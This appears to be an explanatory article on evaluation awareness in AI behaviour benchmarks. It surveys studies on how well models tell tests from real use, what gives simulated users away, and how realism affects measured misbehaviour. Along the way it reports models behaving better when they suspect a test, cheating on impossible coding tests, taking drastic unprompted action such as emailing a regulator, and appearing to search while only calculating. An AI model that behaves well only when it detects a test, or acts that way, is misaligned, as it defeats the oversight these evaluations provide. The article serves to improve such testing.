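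Suppose G writes 1,000 conversations in which users show weak work and ask for an opinion, and the builders count how often a model praises it falsely. The model takes 80% of the conversations for tests. It gives false praise in 2% of those and 15% of the rest, so its score is 4.6%. In real use, it takes only 5% of similar conversations for tests, so it gives false praise in about 14% overall. Testing it on another 1,000 conversations from G would again give a score of about 4.6%, which is only about a third of the rate in real use.

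### How well models tell tests from real use

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 37 open models and 500 chats. It scored each model by AUC, the ranking measure used earlier, where guessing gives 0.5. Of these models, 24 beat chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714. The human baseline from Needham and colleagues was 0.819.

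Some of the models were mostly detecting format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, a 2026 paper, provides prompts that separate format from purpose, so that some real requests look like exam questions and some test items look like casual chat. When Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 of these prompts, the best AUC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it labelled nearly everything in exam format a test. The new prompts may also be unfair to the models, because the casual test items are the opening lines of dialogues from another dataset, and some may contain no sign of their purpose.

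In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to label transcripts of its own work. It recognised ordinary benchmarks as tests with little difficulty. The researchers also searched its reasoning for remarks that it was being tested.

| Source of the transcript | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a behaviour test |
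|---|---|---|
| Real chats | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Real chats with a new final answer | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests of covert misbehaviour | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% |
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.93% | 0% |

Most of these judgements seemed to come from obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions. People wrote the AIME problems, so human authorship does not stop models from recognising a test. The real chats that GPT-5.2 mislabelled as tests came mostly from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

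The last two columns can differ widely. Builders who only search a model's reasoning for mentions of testing will miss cases where the model could identify the test but didn't mention it. Asking the model directly may overstate recognition, because the question may prompt a suspicion the model would not otherwise have had.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took real coding sessions from the UK AI Security Institute and had a model simulate sessions with the same tasks. When shown one session of each kind, the most accurate model picked out the simulation 62% of the time, and most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. But models could still identify scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research.

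Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish clues in the environment, such as implausible users, from clues in the task itself. A task that looks suspicious in a test may look just as suspicious in real use. If the model in the earlier example also took 80% of similar real conversations for tests, its rate of false praise would be 4.6% in both settings. Suspicion distorts the score only when it differs between the test and comparable real use.

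### What gives machine-written users away

User messages written by language models are unusually tidy. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5 reconstructed the hidden last user message in each of 998 real conversations. A model judge scored the messages on how much they resembled a user's, giving the real ones 4.07 on average and the reconstructions 2.94. The gap was widest in the pacing of information.

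*VERA-MH* (2026), a mental health test for chatbots, describes similar habits in its early simulated users, who wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. After a change to the prompt, the users wrote in character and left when the conversation stopped helping them.

More realistic messages may not be enough if the conversation as a whole is implausible. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes a test of whether models flatter users or agree with them too readily. A specialised generator made the first message much harder to distinguish from a real one, but did not improve whole conversations. The judge still cited neat story arcs and the harmful situations themselves as grounds for suspicion. It also cited harmful situations in real chats, but rarely their story arcs.

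These experiments compare machine-written text with real use. They do not include scenarios that people wrote for a test, so they cannot show that replacing G with human writers would solve the problem.

### What an annotator's approval leaves out

An annotator who approves a scenario has judged that it is clear and that its key, or its standard for good behaviour, is correct. Those checks can favour unrealistic text. Here are two invented messages for the false-praise test:

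| Version | User's message |
|---|---|
| Easy to approve | I have spent six months on my first novel and feel nervous about sharing it. Please read the opening below and tell me honestly whether it is ready to send to an agent. |
| Closer to real use | does this work as an opening?? sending it tmrw |

The first message gives the annotator everything needed to decide what an honest answer would be, but it also names the behaviour under test. The second leaves open whether the user wants criticism or a quick proofread, so an annotator might reject it as unclear. If annotators often reject messages like the second, the approved set will look less like real use than the drafts did.

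Builders can ask people about realism separately. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 100 annotators rated machine-generated scenarios, five per scenario. The average scores were 4.10 out of 5 for realism overall and 3.86 for plausibility. The paper attributes the plausibility score partly to deliberate attacks on the models. These ratings measure whether people find a scenario believable, but don't test whether a model could distinguish it from real conversations.

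Variants of one scenario can also share the same fault. Willison (2025) quotes a report in which Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on a set of extreme scenarios because the model often mentioned being tested. The scenarios were many variants of only three situations, so approving more variants would not have helped if the situations themselves were recognisable as tests.

### Comparing scenarios with real transcripts

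Several teams now measure how often a test passes for real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) ask a judge model which of two transcripts is more realistic, one from a test and one from real use. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the test, so a rate of 50% means the judge cannot tell the two apart.

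The choice of real transcripts affects the result. If the test involves a crisis and the real transcripts are routine coding sessions, the judge can identify the test from the crisis alone. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated real chats with harmful requests as less realistic than other real chats. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reduces this problem by using 30 real sessions, 10 of which contain misbehaviour.

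In *Measuring eval awareness*, Menon found that judges comparing two transcripts favoured whichever came second. Moving the test from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. Benchmark builders should show every pair in both orders.

A test can look more realistic when paired with a real transcript than when rated alone. When Menon's judges rated transcripts one at a time, no test scored higher than any real transcript. In balanced pairs, Sonnet 4.5 picked the same tests as more realistic 28% to 45% of the time, and Opus 4.5 did so 4.4% to 7% of the time. Single ratings can also mislead, as Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently mistook real sessions for tests. Benchmark builders therefore need both measures, and they should also have the judge rate real transcripts.

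### Rewriting scenarios and borrowing from real use

The simplest fix is to give the generator more concrete instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) presents a new version of Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and simulates the results of the tested model's actions. Rewriting the scenario instructions, for example by adding specific names, places and background, reduced Claude models' recognition of tests by a median of 21.7%. Using a second model to send implausible messages back for rewriting reduced it by 37.2%, and both changes together reduced it by 47.3%. These are relative reductions in how often models mentioned a test, so they may not reflect cases where a model recognised a test without saying so.

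In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the test-taker criticise each message before the generator sent it. The generator wrote several revisions, and the copy chose the one that looked most like real use. This improved realism for all four test-takers, but GPT-5.5 still picked out the test in 94% of pairs.

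Revision also made scenarios drift from their purpose. The drift was worst with GPT-5.5 as the critic, since its criticism took the scenario's goal into account only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. Using Opus 4.8 as the critic largely fixed this. Builders should check each rewritten scenario against the specification again, because a realistic conversation may no longer test what it was meant to test.

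Real material often helps more than further rewriting. Kissane and colleagues gave the generator real system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), tool definitions and code. Williams and colleagues simulated what a coding agent's tools would return, using the original session, the matching code, records of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

| Change | Judge | Win rate before | Win rate after |
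|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised generator, first message only (*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*) | Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 47% |
| Criticism and revision (Ahlqvist and colleagues) | Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Criticism and revision (Ahlqvist and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Real prompts, tools and code (Kissane and colleagues) | Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| Simulated tools with real records (Williams and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 49.5% |

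The rows differ in their tasks, judges and real transcripts, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The last experiment also started from real sessions and simulated only the final part, which is easier than inventing a whole session.

For chats, builders can keep a real conversation up to a user's message and have the model being tested write the next answer. Williams and colleagues used this method to produce the chats that GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.12% of the time. This low rate is unsurprising because only the final answer was new. Builders without private records can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates of how often OpenAI's models misbehaved were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat, compared with 1.75 when based on recent private chats.

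Real conversations rarely contain the unusual situations that some tests need. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million, so builders will still need written scenarios for rare dangers.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Some experiments tell models directly that they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests and had another model judge the answers. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. If models behaved well only for tests, describing the situation as real should not have made them more careful. Perhaps any reminder that the answer has consequences makes them cautious.

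Other researchers alter a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken signs that it recognises a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this changed compliance with harmful requests, but that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that adding recognition reduced covert harmful behaviour and removing it increased such behaviour. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation that recognising a test changes behaviour, although altering internal activity may also affect other parts of the model's reasoning.

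A model's behaviour may also depend on which kind of test it suspects. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning mentioned a test of ability than when it mentioned a test of safety. But correlations between a model's stated reasoning and its behaviour can fail to replicate. *The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace* reports that an apparent 22-point effect of mentioning a test disappeared in a new, preregistered sample.

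Making scenarios more realistic has often had little effect on behaviour. Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to fix code without altering its tests, one of which was impossible to pass. Using real materials did not significantly change how often it cheated. This is weak evidence that recognition has no effect, because the judge could still pick out about two thirds of the improved scenarios. Anthropic also found broadly similar rates of misbehaviour for most models after it changed Petri. Several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but some apparently did so only because they missed the opportunities, which now came later and among more ordinary material.

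Ahlqvist and colleagues found that misbehaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5 after the scenarios were revised. Much of GPT-5.5's original misbehaviour was drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, which the revised scenarios no longer provoked. The revisions changed the scenarios' content as well as their realism, so the results cannot isolate the effect of models recognising a test.

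Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Since the effect seems to depend on the model and the behaviour, builders should measure it for their own benchmark. They can write a tidy version and a realistic version of each scenario, have annotators confirm that both offer the same opportunity to misbehave, and compare the results. If the results differ, the score may not carry over to real use. Equal results would be less informative, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

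A stronger check is to predict a model's behaviour before its release and compare the prediction with what happens afterwards. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model. Predictions based on answers to real conversations got the direction right in 12 cases, while those based on deliberately difficult prompts were right in seven. The method still made large errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while appearing to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2. The team traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.
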